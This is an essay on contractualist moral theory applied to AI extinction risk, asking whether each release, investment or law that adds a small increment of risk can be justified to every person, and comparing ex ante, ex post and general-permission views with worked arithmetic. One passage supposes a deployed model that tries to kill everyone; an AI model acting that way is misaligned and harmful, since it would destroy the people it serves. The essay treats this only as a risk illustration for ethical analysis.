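# Contractualism and the extinction risk that each AI decision adds

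## Complaints, small risks and the total risk from AI

Contractualism, in the sense used here, is the moral theory that acting rightly means acting in ways one can justify to every person affected. It comes from the Harvard philosopher T. M. Scanlon, whose 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other* is the starting point for most of the later literature. A contractualist asks what each affected person, considered individually, could say against an act, whereas a utilitarian asks which act produces the most good in total. Philosophers call a person's objection a complaint, or sometimes a claim.

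Most dangerous acts are not certain to harm anyone, so contractualists must decide how strong a complaint is when the harm is only possible. On one influential view, the complaint weakens in proportion to the probability, so a 1% chance of death grounds a complaint 1% as strong as certain death would. This view has a problem when a large danger comes from many small contributions. Many AI researchers put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or something comparably bad, at 10% or more. If they are right, everyone alive has a serious complaint. But nobody decides on AI as a whole. Companies release particular models, investors fund particular firms, and legislatures pass or reject particular bills. Any one of these decisions may change the chance of extinction so little that there is almost no complaint against it.

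### Scanlon's test

On Scanlon's account, an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. He applies this test to principles, not directly to single acts, and compares principles by what would follow if people generally adopted them. Whether someone has a complaint depends on whether they could reasonably reject the principle, not on whether they actually protest.

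To decide whether a person can reasonably reject a principle, a contractualist starts with the reasons she has to object on her own behalf. These are often losses of well-being, but they need not be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* gives the example of a rule that assigns burdens by race. A person can object to this rule because it fails to respect her, even if a random rule would burden someone else just as heavily. She then has to consider what the alternatives would do to others. If every alternative would burden some other person much more than the principle burdens her, she cannot reasonably reject it. The principle that no one can reasonably reject is the one for which the strongest individual complaint is weakest.

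Contractualism does not allow different people's complaints to be added together. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) illustrates this with a choice between saving Ann from a terminal illness and sparing any number of other people a mild headache. A contractualist saves Ann however many others there are, because none of them has a complaint nearly as strong as hers, whereas a utilitarian would prevent the headaches if there were enough of them. According to *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen 2019), Scanlon's motive is to have morality protect individuals from being sacrificed for the general good.

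The ban has awkward results when the competing complaints are closer in size. Suppose a lifeguard has time to reach only one of two rocks, with five swimmers stranded on one and a single swimmer on the other. Each of the six has the same complaint against being left to drown, and none of the five can cite their number as a reason on her own behalf, so it seems the lifeguard should toss a coin. Scanlon tried to avoid this by treating the extra people as tie-breakers, but that does not help where the burdens are slightly unequal. Derek Parfit imagined a choice between one person suffering agony for a hundred years and a million people each suffering it for a hundred years minus a day. Compared one by one, the single person has the strongest complaint, so a contractualist seems bound to let the million suffer.

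Cases like Parfit's are the usual reason for adopting a compromise called *partial aggregation*. On this view, many smaller claims can together outweigh a larger one, but only if each is *relevant*, meaning strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim to count at all. Claims to avoid paralysis might be relevant to a claim to avoid death, in which case enough of them would outweigh it. Claims to avoid a headache would not be relevant, so even a billion of them would count for nothing against Ann's life. Those who accept the compromise still have to say how strong a claim must be to be relevant.

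### Ex ante and ex post

The account so far does not cover risk. Suppose Bob lives in a large city, benefits all his life from his own and other people's driving, and then dies in an accident that was not the driver's fault. Looking back, Bob lost more from the permission to drive than anyone would have lost from a ban. If contractualists measure his complaint by that outcome, it seems they must forbid driving, along with aviation and bridge-building, because in a large population such activities are practically certain to kill somebody. If they measure it by his prospects beforehand, he has little to complain about, because he faced a very small risk in exchange for large and nearly certain benefits.

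Measuring complaints by the harm that victims will actually suffer, whoever they turn out to be, is *ex post* contractualism. Measuring them by each person's expected harm, the size of the harm times its probability, is *ex ante* contractualism. The standard test cases come from Johann Frick, who defends the ex ante view. A virus will kill one million children unless the authorities produce a vaccine, and they can produce only one:

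- The paralysing vaccine saves every child for certain, but leaves each of them with one permanently paralysed leg.
- The risky vaccine gives every child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, with the outcomes independent of one another.
- The selective vaccine protects 999,000 children completely and is certain to fail for 1,000 others, whose names the authorities already know.

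The outcomes of the paralysing vaccine and the selective one are both certain, and contractualists of both kinds choose the paralysing one. Each of the 1,000 named children would lose her life under the selective vaccine, and nobody would lose anything close to that under the paralysing one.

Ex post and ex ante contractualists disagree about whether to choose the paralysing vaccine or the risky one. The chance that the risky vaccine kills at least one child is 1 − 0.999^1,000,000, which is practically 1, and the expected number of deaths is 1,000. An ex post contractualist therefore reasons that somebody will have a complaint about being killed, which outweighs any child's complaint about paralysis, and chooses paralysis for all. An ex ante contractualist multiplies each child's complaint about death by its probability, 0.001, and finds it far weaker than a complaint about certain paralysis,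 so she chooses the risky vaccine. In Rüger's illustration, a life in full health is worth 10, a life with one paralysed leg 8 and death 0, so the paralysing vaccine is worth 8 to each child and the risky one 0.999 × 10 = 9.99.

Frick's main argument is that anyone who cared only about one particular child would choose 9.99 over 8, and that the same is true for each of the million children. Someone who picks the risky vaccine can therefore tell every child, including those who later die, that it was the best choice for her on the evidence, which someone who picks paralysis cannot do. Rüger rejects Frick's view but calls this argument "very seductive".

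One objection to the ex ante view is that it makes too much depend on whether anyone knows who the victim will be. In Sophia Reibetanz Moreau's example, which Suikkanen retells, a hundred labourers are about to work a field that contains one unexploded mine. You can remove the mine, but you will certainly catch pneumonia. If you stay in bed, one labourer will certainly suffer an injury ten times as bad as pneumonia. Counting your pneumonia as 1, each labourer's ex ante complaint is only 10 × 1% = 0.1, so you may stay in bed. Reibetanz Moreau thinks this is a mistake. Everyone knows there will be a victim, and not knowing who it will be seems a poor reason to shrink the complaint to a hundredth of its size.

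Rüger's own case makes a related point about summing. A villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes and lets you choose whether he kills the one in the weak box or disfigures the other 25. Disfigurement lowers the value of a hostage's life from 10 to 9.5, and death lowers it to 0. If you can see who is in the weak box, any contractualist will tell you to save that person. But suppose the boxes are opaque, and neither you nor the hostages know who is where. Each hostage's expected value is then about 9.62 if the villain kills one person (25/26 × 10) and about 9.52 if he disfigures 25. An ex ante contractualist must therefore let him kill. Rüger concludes that ex ante reasoning indirectly allows the summing that contractualists set out to avoid, since the 25 small harms have in effect outweighed a death.

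Scanlon defended the ex post view in 1998, partly because a rule conscripting a few randomly chosen people for dangerous medical experiments might be in everyone's interest beforehand. He later changed his mind, crediting an early version of Frick's article. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contractualists now favour either the ex ante view or some hybrid. Others, including Rüger, Reibetanz Moreau and Michael Otsuka, defend ex post versions. Suikkanen's proposal keeps the ex post perspective but lets people object to the risks they have lived under as well as the harms they suffered.

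Ex ante contractualists do not have to approve of every small risk. The risky vaccine is permissible because the child who bears the risk also gets the benefit. An Amish farmer who lives under a flight path and wants nothing from air travel has a complaint even before any accident, though a tiny one, because he bears a risk from falling debris and gets nothing in return. Contractualists who want to permit flying usually answer that he benefits from a broader freedom to pursue one's own way of life, including through risky activities. The farmer's case is relevant to AI because the risk of extinction falls both on people who gain a great deal from the technology and on people who gain nothing.

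### Estimates of the danger

Published estimates of the danger from AI often measure different things, and few concern extinction alone. The research group AI Impacts asked researchers who had published at leading AI venues how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey. The group collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The analysis included 1,580 respondents, and only about one in ten invited researchers replied.

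Newer forecasts, from May and June 2026, concern catastrophe, which the survey's organisers defined as more than a tenth of humanity dying within five years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and at 10% if it is rapid. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) set the bar for "catastrophic" much lower, at more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses. They also cite an earlier forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%.

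These differences matter a lot to a contractualist, because a person's complaint depends on what may happen to that person. A 10% chance of extinction gives everyone a 10% chance of dying. A 10% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity gives the average person a 1% chance of dying. Permanent disempowerment might leave everyone alive, in which case the complaint against it would be about something other than death.

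### A 10% risk in a thousand parts

For the arithmetic it helps to fix on a simple case. Suppose that AI carries a 10% risk of human extinction, and that this *whole risk* comes from 1,000 equal and independent decisions. (Both numbers are illustrations. Real decisions are uneven and depend on one another.) For humanity to survive with probability 0.9, it must survive each decision with probability 0.9^(1/1000). The *increment*, the amount by which one decision raises the probability of extinction, is then

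1 − 0.9^(1/1000) ≈ 0.000105,

or about 0.0105%, which is 1 in 9,500. A thousand such increments sum to slightly more than 10%, since two decisions can both prove fatal in the same possible future and humanity can only die out once.

Let a complaint against certain death have a weight of 1. On the ex ante view, each person's complaint against the whole risk weighs 0.1, and her complaint against any one of the decisions weighs about 0.0001. If extinction would come at once, the whole risk shortens the expected life of someone with forty years left by four years, and one decision shortens it by about a day and a half. Quite ordinary interests can outweigh a loss that small. An engineer who would lose her job if her company cancelled a release would lose the equivalent of much less than four years of life, but probably more than a day and a half. In a one-by-one comparison, her complaint against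 cancelling would then outweigh any other person's complaint against going ahead.

But across 8 billion people, a risk of 0.000105 each amounts to about 840,000 expected deaths per decision. A contractualist who forbids summing complaints across people cannot count that total. An act certain to kill one stranger gives that stranger a complaint of weight 1, about 9,500 times stronger than anyone's complaint against the AI decision.

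Moving to the ex post view does not obviously restore the complaint. Ex post contractualists object to the risky vaccine because independent risks spread over a million children make it practically certain that some child will die. A single AI decision, however, has a 99.99% chance of killing nobody and a 0.01% chance of killing everybody, so we don't know that it will have any victims. Even with a total risk of 10%, there will probably be no victims. Frick's cases are about vaccines, and applying them to AI this way is an inference.

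When many small decisions together carry a large risk of extinction, a contractualist could assess them in several ways. She could judge each decision by the risk it adds, and accept that the complaint against most of them is tiny. She could judge the principle that lets every developer in the same position go ahead, based on what happens if they all do. She could treat the developers as acting together and ask whether they can jointly justify the whole risk. Or she could keep judging single decisions but give up the strict ban on summing complaints, so that the small complaints of billions of people add up.

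## The case for judging each decision by the risk it adds

Ex ante contractualists can judge each decision by the risk it adds without changing their theory, because they already measure the strength of a person's complaint against an act by how much the act would lower her expected well-being compared with not acting. Any risk that she would face either way cancels out.

Suppose one developer in the running example cancels a release while the other 999 decisions go ahead. Everyone's risk of extinction falls from 10% to about 9.99%. The developer cannot spare anyone the remaining 9.99%, since it depends on what other people do, so it seems wrong to ask her to justify it. If each person could hold the whole 10% against her, they could hold it against the other 999 agents too. Each person's complaints would then have a total weight of 1,000 × 0.1 = 100, although nobody has more than one life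 to lose. (If another company would release a similar model anyway, the difference she makes is smaller still.)

### Why small reductions in risk give weak claims

Philosophers have worked out this arithmetic mostly for decisions that lower a risk. In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Emma Curran (2025) imagines a philanthropist called Arthur who can afford only one of two projects. He can pay to treat ten patients, who will certainly die without the treatment and almost certainly survive with it, or he can fund AI security research. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk that an AI-related catastrophe will kill them all during their lifetimes, and the research would cut that risk to five in ten million. That would save 100,000,000 × 0.0000005 = 50 lives in expectation, 40 more than the treatment.

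Curran argues that contractualists must still choose the patients. On the ex ante view, each patient's claim has a weight of nearly 1 and each citizen's claim has a weight of 0.0000005, so a patient's claim is about two million times stronger than a citizen's.

Ex post contractualism gives each citizen the same tiny claim to the research as ex ante contractualism does, because the catastrophe would kill either everybody or nobody. If each citizen ran a separate risk, Arthur could expect about fifty more deaths without the research, and he could cite those deaths to justify himself to the patients. But because the citizens share a single risk, he can be 99.99995% sure that his donation would save no one, and an ex post contractualist has to discount each citizen's complaint accordingly.

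Partial aggregation doesn't help the citizens either, she argues, because their claims are not relevant to the patients' claims. Under her test, which she adapts from Alex Voorhoeve, a smaller claim is relevant to a larger one only if you could permissibly refuse to bear the smaller burden to spare someone else the larger one. If Harry sees a child choking across a road with poor visibility, and nobody else is there to help, most people think he must cross despite a tiny chance that a car will kill him. By this test, then, a tiny risk of death is not relevant to a nearly certain death. But the test concerns what one person may refuse for her own sake, and someone who thinks that numbers matter could doubt that it settles what 100 million people may ask for.

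One could also judge relevance first and discount afterwards. The citizens' complaints would then enter the comparison as complaints against death, and together they would outweigh the patients' complaints. Curran replies with the case of a new flight path that would save many travellers a lot of time but carry a tiny risk of a plane falling on the only inhabitant of an island. If contractualists judged relevance before discounting, they would have to forbid the route however small the risk, because the travellers' convenience would be irrelevant next to a death.

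### A one-in-10,000 reduction

Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, a post by Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author, makes a similar argument about charity. AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bednets. The argument starts from the usual contractualist rule that many trivial harms cannot outweigh a grave one.

It then extends this to risks. Suppose Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, 200 other people each have a 1% chance, and you can remove either Amy's risk or everyone else's. Helping the 200 would save two lives in expectation and helping Amy only half a life, but Amy's claim is fifty times stronger than any other person's, so an ex ante contractualist should probably help Amy.

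The last step is that bednets reduce some people's risk of death by much more than a donation against extinction reduces anyone's. For extinction, Rethink Priorities uses a reduction of one basis point, or 1 in 10,000, which it describes as a common assumption.

That is almost the same size as the increment in the running example (1 in 9,500), and 200 times what Arthur's donation achieves. A person's claim to a one-basis-point reduction therefore has a weight of about 0.0001. Whether a child's claim to a bednet is stronger depends on how much the net lowers that child's risk of dying, and according to the post, this reduction may also be fairly small. If, for illustration, a net lowers the risk by 1 in 1,000, the child's claim is ten times stronger than anyone's claim to the extinction work. That gap is much smaller than the one in Arthur's case, and those who accept partial aggregation might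 well let the weaker claims add up.

Rethink Priorities concedes that even a contractualist should favor work to prevent extinction over work on poverty if AI is dangerous enough and a donor can reduce the danger enough. It doubts that most people's views about AI imply this.

### Future people and people now alive

Both arguments are mainly aimed at longtermism, the view that we often ought to do whatever most improves the prospects of people in the far future. Some of their steps apply only to those people. For example, Rethink Priorities points out that any particular possible person is extremely unlikely to exist, even if we know who the parents will be, because a man produces about two trillion sperm in his lifetime and a woman has some 350,000 eggs. That is no reason to discount the claims of people who are already alive.

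Curran instead assumes that future people have the same sort of claims as everyone else, and argues that these claims are weak because we have so little control over the far future. The premise about control is much less plausible for a company deciding whether to release a model next month, because the company fully controls the release, even if it can't control everything the model does afterwards.

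The rest of her argument also applies to people who are already alive, as Arthur's 100 million citizens are. Contractualists still measure a complaint by the difference an act makes and compare complaints one by one, and an extinction event still kills everybody or nobody.

Curran argues that even if the risk from AI is far higher than one in a million, people's claims are weak because the agent can reduce that risk only slightly. She allows that we might owe a little extra to people in very great danger. But in general, someone who faces a 10% risk has no stronger claim to a reduction of 0.01 percentage points than someone who faces a 1% risk. For people now alive, the strength of the claim therefore depends mostly on how far a particular decision can change the risk, which is an empirical question. A law that cut the risk from 10% to 5% would give every living person a claim of 0.05, nearly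 500 times the weight of the complaint against one release in the running example.

### The discount applies to safety work too

A developer who uses the increment view to defend a risky release must also apply it to requests for safeguards. Suppose that an extra month of testing would lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 9,500. Each person's claim to the testing is then worth about a day and a half of life, the same as each person's complaint against a release that adds this much risk. If the delay would take more than a day and a half from some patient's life, because the model would help to find her a treatment, her complaint is stronger. The developer would then have to skip the test, just as Arthur has to turn down the research.

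A contractualist could try to avoid this symmetry by giving more weight to harms an agent causes than to harms she fails to prevent. Rethink Priorities suggests that causing harm is, if anything, harder to justify than failing to prevent it. But even if we multiply the complaint against the release by ten, its weight is only 0.001, and fairly modest interests would still outweigh it.

Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, raises a similar problem for contractualism. In Curran's example, a volcano above a city of ten million people has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing them all. An engineering project would protect everyone, but the money could instead save Donald, who is dying of an illness in another city. The project would save 5,000 lives in expectation, yet contractualists seem bound to save Donald. Curran thinks this is very hard to accept, since governments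 seem obliged to protect people from natural disasters.

She suggests that ex post contractualists could judge a whole programme of disaster protection instead of a single project. Any one project will probably save nobody, but a government that protects many towns against many hazards can be almost certain of saving someone. She doubts that this would work for catastrophic risks, because each measure changes the probability so little that the programme would need an impractical number of them. Her doubt fits the running example, where even a programme that removed all 1,000 increments would have a 90% chance of saving nobody, so each person's claim to it would have a weight of 0.1.

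Curran also points out that judging whole programmes allows useless projects to pass alongside useful ones. If a programme saves enough lives, a government can add a project that achieves nothing, and the programme will still pass as long as the addition doesn't burden anyone too much. I think the same is true of harmful additions, and that this is one of the better arguments for the increment view. Suppose a company's research does a great deal of good overall, and the company adds a release that benefits hardly anyone and slightly raises the risk of extinction. The company's work as a whole may still be easy to justify. People can object to the release only if it is judged separately.

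### Frick's decomposition test

Scanlon once worried that the ex ante view would allow a lottery that picks people for dangerous medical experiments. Frick answers with the decomposition test, which Bastian Steuwer's *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (2021) describes as a requirement that each action be justifiable to each person. The lottery consists of two actions. Drawing the names passes the test, but experimenting on the people chosen fails it, so the scheme is wrong. By the time of the experiments, those people face severe harm, and no one else would gain as much as they would lose.

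Steuwer applies the test to a wartime story from Anatol Rapoport, who could not vouch for its truth. Pilots at an air base had a one-in-four chance of surviving their missions. If half of them, chosen by lot, had flown with extra bombs and too little fuel to return, the other half could have stayed behind, and each pilot's chance of survival before the draw would have risen to one in two. But after drawing the names, the commanders would have had to send particular pilots to certain death.

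Although the test looks at one action at a time, it does not license dividing AI development into a thousand separate decisions. The test requires every stage of a scheme to be justifiable, but it doesn't follow that a scheme is justifiable whenever all its stages are. Dividing the medical lottery into stages reveals a strong complaint that was hidden, whereas dividing the whole risk in the running example makes a strong complaint disappear. Adopting a programme is also an action, so an agent who adopts one has to justify that too.

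Frick's argument for the risky vaccine doesn't justify judging each AI decision separately either. The argument can be applied to each child separately because vaccinating one child doesn't affect another's prospects, but each additional AI decision puts the same people at risk again.

### When the danger is fixed but unknown

The calculations so far treat all probabilities alike, but Steuwer thinks contractualists should distinguish chance from ignorance. Before you toss a coin, there is a 50% chance it will land heads. Once it has landed and you have covered it with your hand, the result is settled and the 50% describes only what you know. On his *objective ex ante* view, contractualists should discount a complaint for chance but not for ignorance about who the victim is.

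In his examples, a government can avert a disaster in one of two ways. One way costs Bob Johnson, who lives in Florida, a leg. The other endangers forty million Californians:

- In Dust, the government releases a dust cloud that will kill exactly one Californian, who has a rare genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who she is.
- In Wheel, an indeterministic roulette wheel kills exactly one Californian.
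- In Gas, there is a one-in-forty-million chance that a gas turns toxic and kills every Californian.

Each option kills one person in expectation. Steuwer says that in Dust the cloud is already certain to kill a particular person, so her complaint counts in full and Bob should lose his leg. In Wheel, nobody is certain to die until the wheel has spun, so each complaint gets only one forty-millionth of its full weight and the government may spin it. He calls the victim in Dust doomed and the victim in Wheel luckless. The government can truthfully tell a luckless victim, but not a doomed one, that she had an excellent chance of surviving.

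Of the three cases, Gas is the most like extinction. All Californians share the same fate, so even an ex post contractualist can find no complaint weightier than a one in forty million risk. Steuwer concludes that this contractualist should permit the gas unless she is willing to add up trivial complaints. Curran treats the AI catastrophe the same way.

An AI model may be more like Dust than Gas. Suppose that training has already settled whether a model will try to kill everyone once it is widely deployed, and that its developer thinks there is a 1-in-9,500 probability that it will. That probability reflects the developer's ignorance. Everyone has a complaint of full weight if the model is dangerous, because releasing it dooms them all, and nobody has a complaint if it is safe.

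The objective view needs some interpretation here. In Dust, the government knows that there is a victim but not who she is, whereas the developer doesn't know whether there will be any victims. If the developer could never discount complaints for that kind of ignorance, the slightest doubt about a model would give everyone a full complaint, and she could hardly release anything. The answer also can't depend on whether the model is in fact dangerous, because Steuwer wants a standard that agents can follow on the evidence they have. The natural remaining option is to discount by the probability that the model is dangerous, which brings each complaint back to 1 in 9,500. So the objective view probably gives people little extra protection against a hidden danger, unless contractualists treat being doomed as a further ground for complaint.

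The distinction is controversial. Frick treats all probabilities as matters of what we know, and Rüger doubts that objective chances exist at the physical level. Steuwer replies that chance depends on the level of description. Even if physics determines how a coin will land, the facts we could describe in terms of people and coins do not, and people make choices at that level. On this view, the danger from a model may be partly fixed and partly a matter of chance, because what a model does also depends on its users and on events after its release.

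Even if ignorance weakens a complaint, a developer can't choose to stay ignorant. Frick considers a vaccine that will fail for certain children, whom a very expensive test could identify. According to Rüger, Frick permits the vaccine because there are justifiable limits on how much we must spend to find out more. A developer who could cheaply check whether her model is dangerous can't appeal to those limits.

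### Ten small releases instead of one

If contractualists judge each decision separately, a developer might be able to shrink every complaint about the risk by dividing her release into stages. Suppose that a release would add 1% to the risk of extinction, which takes about five months of expected life from someone with forty years left. The strongest complaint against cancelling it comes from an employee who would lose her job, which is as bad for her as losing a month of life. The release is therefore wrong. The developer now divides it into ten stages, each adding about 0.1%, or a loss of fifteen days. If the employee would lose her job when any one stage was cancelled, her complaint is the stronger one at every stage, and the developer may carry out all ten.

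Splitting the release works here only because cancelling any one stage would cost the employee as much as cancelling them all, while each stage carries just part of the risk. If cancelling one stage cost her a tenth as much, she would lose three days' worth against everyone else's fifteen, and each stage would be as wrong as the original release. Splitting could also work if contractualists ignored all complaints below a certain size.

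Defenders of the increment view can reply that one agent's plan should be judged as a whole. Steuwer says that contractualism is concerned with the actions in an agent's choice set, and this developer can choose whether to carry out the whole plan or abandon it. Carrying it out adds a 1% risk, so she has to justify 1%, however many stages she announces. On this view, she doesn't have to answer for other companies' releases, because she can't cancel those. If she watches for trouble after each stage and is able to stop, the whole plan may add less than 1%, and the lower risk weakens the complaint against it.

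The reply is less convincing once the plan is under way. After nine stages, abandoning the plan would spare each person only fifteen days, which is less than the employee would lose. To condemn the tenth stage, a defender has to add that wrongly starting a plan doesn't give people permission to finish it. That seems plausible, but it goes beyond comparing the options that remain. A company that never adopts a plan and decides on each new model when it is ready raises a similar difficulty. If it ends up making 50 of the 1,000 decisions in the running example, it adds about 0.5% to the risk, or eleven weeks of expected life lost for someone with forty years left, although no single decision takes more than a day and a half from that person.

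The reply doesn't help if ten independent companies each carry out one stage. Steuwer objects to the ex post view with a comparable case. Every Californian will lose a little finger to a pollutant unless the authorities release a chemical that exposes each resident to an independent one-in-forty-million risk of death. The chance that somebody dies is 63% across the state, but only about 1% in Santa Barbara County, which has 450,000 residents. So an ex post contractualist may have to forbid the state to release the chemical while permitting every county to do so. Steuwer calls this absurd, since each resident's situation is the same either way.

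The ex ante view avoids this result because each Californian faces only her own county's chemical. But all ten AI companies endanger the same people. On the increment view, it is wrong for one company to add 1% to everyone's risk but permissible for ten companies to add 0.1% each, even though everyone loses the same five months either way.

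## The case for judging the general permission

Because Scanlon's test applies to principles and not directly to single acts, it can be used to object to the ten companies together. All ten rely on the same permission, so a contractualist who follows Scanlon should ask whether people could reject a permission that adds 1% to everyone's risk.

### How Scanlon assesses a principle

When people generally accept a principle, the consequences include more than the acts it permits. In a passage that Salomon (2024) quotes in *Maxim and Principle Contractualism*, Scanlon also counts what people leave undone and the effects of having to reason as the principle requires.

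People object from typical positions, which Scanlon's followers call standpoints. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, recalls his example of the Joneses, a fortunate family who will probably never need rescuing. Their luck makes no difference to the case for a principle of mutual aid, which rests on how much help matters to someone who needs it and how much trouble it is to give. According to Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, a standpoint is only a device for representing real people, so we can ignore it if we are certain that nobody occupies it. But everyone alive occupies the standpoint of a person exposed to the risk of extinction from AI.

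Salomon notes that someone can reasonably reject a principle, even when other people have stronger reasons for wanting it, if an alternative would serve those reasons well enough and leave nobody with an equally serious objection. So it isn't enough for a developer to show that a permission is better than a total ban.

### Adding burdens within one life

Suppose you have a spare twenty dollars and can either go to the cinema or give it to a charity that will certainly feed someone hungry. If contractualists looked only at this occasion, you would have to give the money away, since missing a film is trivial next to hunger. Most people think you may sometimes see the film, as long as you help on other occasions. Rahul Kumar, whose argument Salomon adopts, explains this by considering the principle that you must always help when helping would burden you less than going without would burden the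 other person. Anyone who lived by this principle would lose control of her life, because the next demand could always upset her plans. She can object to this combined burden, although each demand is small.

Elizabeth Ashford doubts that this keeps morality moderate. In *The Demandingness of Scanlon's Contractualism* (2003), she argues that there are always more people in danger, so a principle of rescue can require the same person to help again and again. The rescuer's burdens add up, but someone who dies for lack of help still loses more. She concludes that contractualism is no less demanding than utilitarianism. Kumar and Ashford disagree about how heavy the rescuer's total burden is, but both let the rescuer add it up. A rescuer who has given up a hundred evenings can cite all of them in one complaint, but a contractualist can't combine the complaints of a hundred strangers who would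 each lose one evening.

### A permission to add small risks

The risks from different AI decisions also fall on the same people. Someone with forty years left loses only a day and a half to each decision in the running example, but she can object that a general permission to make all 1,000 takes four years from her. The ban on aggregation prevents her from adding her neighbour's four years to her own, but not from adding up the risks that different companies impose on her. Neither Scanlon nor Ashford discusses extinction, so this step is an inference. Reibetanz Moreau takes a similar step for expected harm. According to James, she assesses a person's prospects under a principle by that person's overall chances over time.

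The general permission can be wrong even when every comparison between single acts favours it. If losing her job is as bad for an engineer as losing a month of life, her complaint against cancelling a release outweighs anyone's complaint against the release, which is worth a day and a half of life. The general permission covers 1,000 such engineers, but each has only one job to lose, so the strongest complaint against withdrawing the permission is still worth a month. The strongest complaint against keeping it is worth about four years, because each person bears the risk from all 1,000 releases.

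Judging the general permission also answers the worry that people would be holding the same 10% risk against 1,000 different agents. Each person has a single complaint against the permission, with a weight of 0.1. If she can reasonably reject the permission, each release that depends on it is wrong, even though no developer has caused more than a thousandth of the danger.

Benefits also add up within a life, and they may be very large. Suppose Maya is healthy and has forty years left. Leo will die in a year unless AI research finds a cure, which would give him forty years too. Their expected remaining years under three principles might be as follows, using invented numbers and assuming that extinction would come at once.

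| Principle | Risk of extinction | Leo's chance of a cure | Maya's years | Leo's years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release freely | 10% | 20% | 36.0 | 7.9 |
| Release after an independent check | 2% | 15% | 39.2 | 6.7 |
| Release nothing | 0% | 0% | 40.0 | 1.0 |

If the only alternative to free release were a ban, free release would win, because Leo would lose 6.9 years under the ban and Maya loses only 4 without it. The general permission view therefore doesn't condemn every permission that carries a 10% risk. But Maya can point to the independent check. She loses 3.2 more years under free release than under checking, whereas Leo loses only 1.2 more under checking than under free release. Checking also beats the ban, under which Leo would lose another 5.7 years to save Maya 0.8. On its own, then, the 10% figure shows at most that developers need a good answer to people who ask why they didn't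 adopt a safer rule.

### How widely to describe the permission

Any release falls under many permissions at once, and the total risk depends on which one we assess. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 decisions in the running example are releases of AI models and the rest are investments, laws and sales of computing hardware. Suppose also that 100 of the 400 releases involve a model more capable than any before it and lack an independently checked *safety case*, a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

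- A permission to release software covers all 400 dangerous releases, as well as millions of harmless ones. The risk it allows is 1 − 0.9^0.4, or about 4.1%, which costs someone with forty years left about twenty months. Withdrawing it would cost people nearly everything they do with computers.
- A permission to release a model covers the same 400 releases and allows the same 4.1%. Withdrawing it would cost much less, though people would still lose every useful AI product.
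- A permission to release a model more capable than any before it without an independently checked safety case covers only 100 releases. It allows 1 − 0.9^0.1, or about 1.05%, which is five months of expected life. Withdrawing it would mostly cost a delay while somebody checks.

The 1.05% figure depends on the assumption that all the decisions are equally dangerous, which is least plausible here. If danger rises with capability, those 100 releases might account for three of the 4.1 percentage points, a loss of more than fourteen months of expected life.

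A developer who can choose how to describe her release can make it look harmless. If she describes it as one of ten million software releases, for example, the average release adds an extinction risk of about 1 in 240 million. But under contractualism, people could reject a permission to release any software, because an alternative rule could require a safety case for record-breaking models and permit all other releases. That rule would keep nearly all of the benefits and remove a good part of the risk.

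The opposite move is to describe the permission so narrowly that it applies only once, to the release of this model by this company on this Tuesday. The total risk is then 1 in 9,500, the same as on the increment view. One reply is that principles have to guide people's reasoning, so they can be only so specific about which risks an agent should track. James thinks this has considerable force for ex ante contractualists. Another is that a principle that singles out one agent needs a reason for doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a lawn that survives as long as 90% of people keep off it. Someone can reasonably reject a rule that lets a privileged racial minority walk on the grass, even though the lawn would survive, because race is no reason to exempt anyone. Similarly, a company that wants its own permission has to show that it differs from its rivals in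 a way that matters to the people at risk, such as having safer models, and not just in its name or release date.

The problem is harder if developers propose ten permissions, for medical models, coding models, models that run factories and so on, each covering 40 of the 400 dangerous releases. The differences between these permissions are real, and each allows a risk of only about 0.42%, or two months of expected life. Dividing the permission has shrunk the complaints, just as dividing a release did. Scanlon's formula may help, because it says that an act is wrong if any *set* of principles that no one could reasonably reject would disallow it. If people may reject the set as a whole, they can object to the 4.1% risk that the ten permissions allow together. But that doesn't yet tell us which permissions to withdraw or tighten. To decide that, we have to compare what people would lose by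 giving up each permission with how much doing so would reduce the risk.

### Fried's charge and James's reply

If people may object to risks in total, they might be able to object to almost everything. In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, the legal scholar Barbara Fried argues that contractualists have no workable rule for ordinary risky conduct. On her account, some of their principles are aggregation under another name. The others work only for a few odd cases, and would rule out all action if we extended them to everyday activities that carry some risk of harm.

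The result depends on whether people object ex post or ex ante. Ex post, Fried thinks, virtually every principle fails, because anyone it kills can object, just as a road victim could object to driving. Ex ante, she thinks, if people know only their prospects and the good and bad chances are spread evenly, each will favour the principle that gives them the best expected outcome. That will be roughly the principle that maximises total well-being, which is the view contractualists wanted to avoid.

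Zameska's charge against the ex post view is strongest against versions that never discount for probability, which is how she uses the term. In one of her examples, you may point a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at somebody and pull the trigger. On this view, the person's complaint is "I will die", and it has the full weight of a death even though she has a five-in-six chance of surviving. If that is right, everyone has a full-weight complaint against a release that adds a 1-in-9,500 chance of extinction, and also against a release a million times safer. A developer couldn't use such a theory to tell careful releases from reckless ones. Ex post contractualists such as Curran and Steuwer avoid this problem by discounting complaints when there may be no victims at all. For extinction, they give each person a complaint of about 0.1 against the general permission, the same as on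 the ex ante view.

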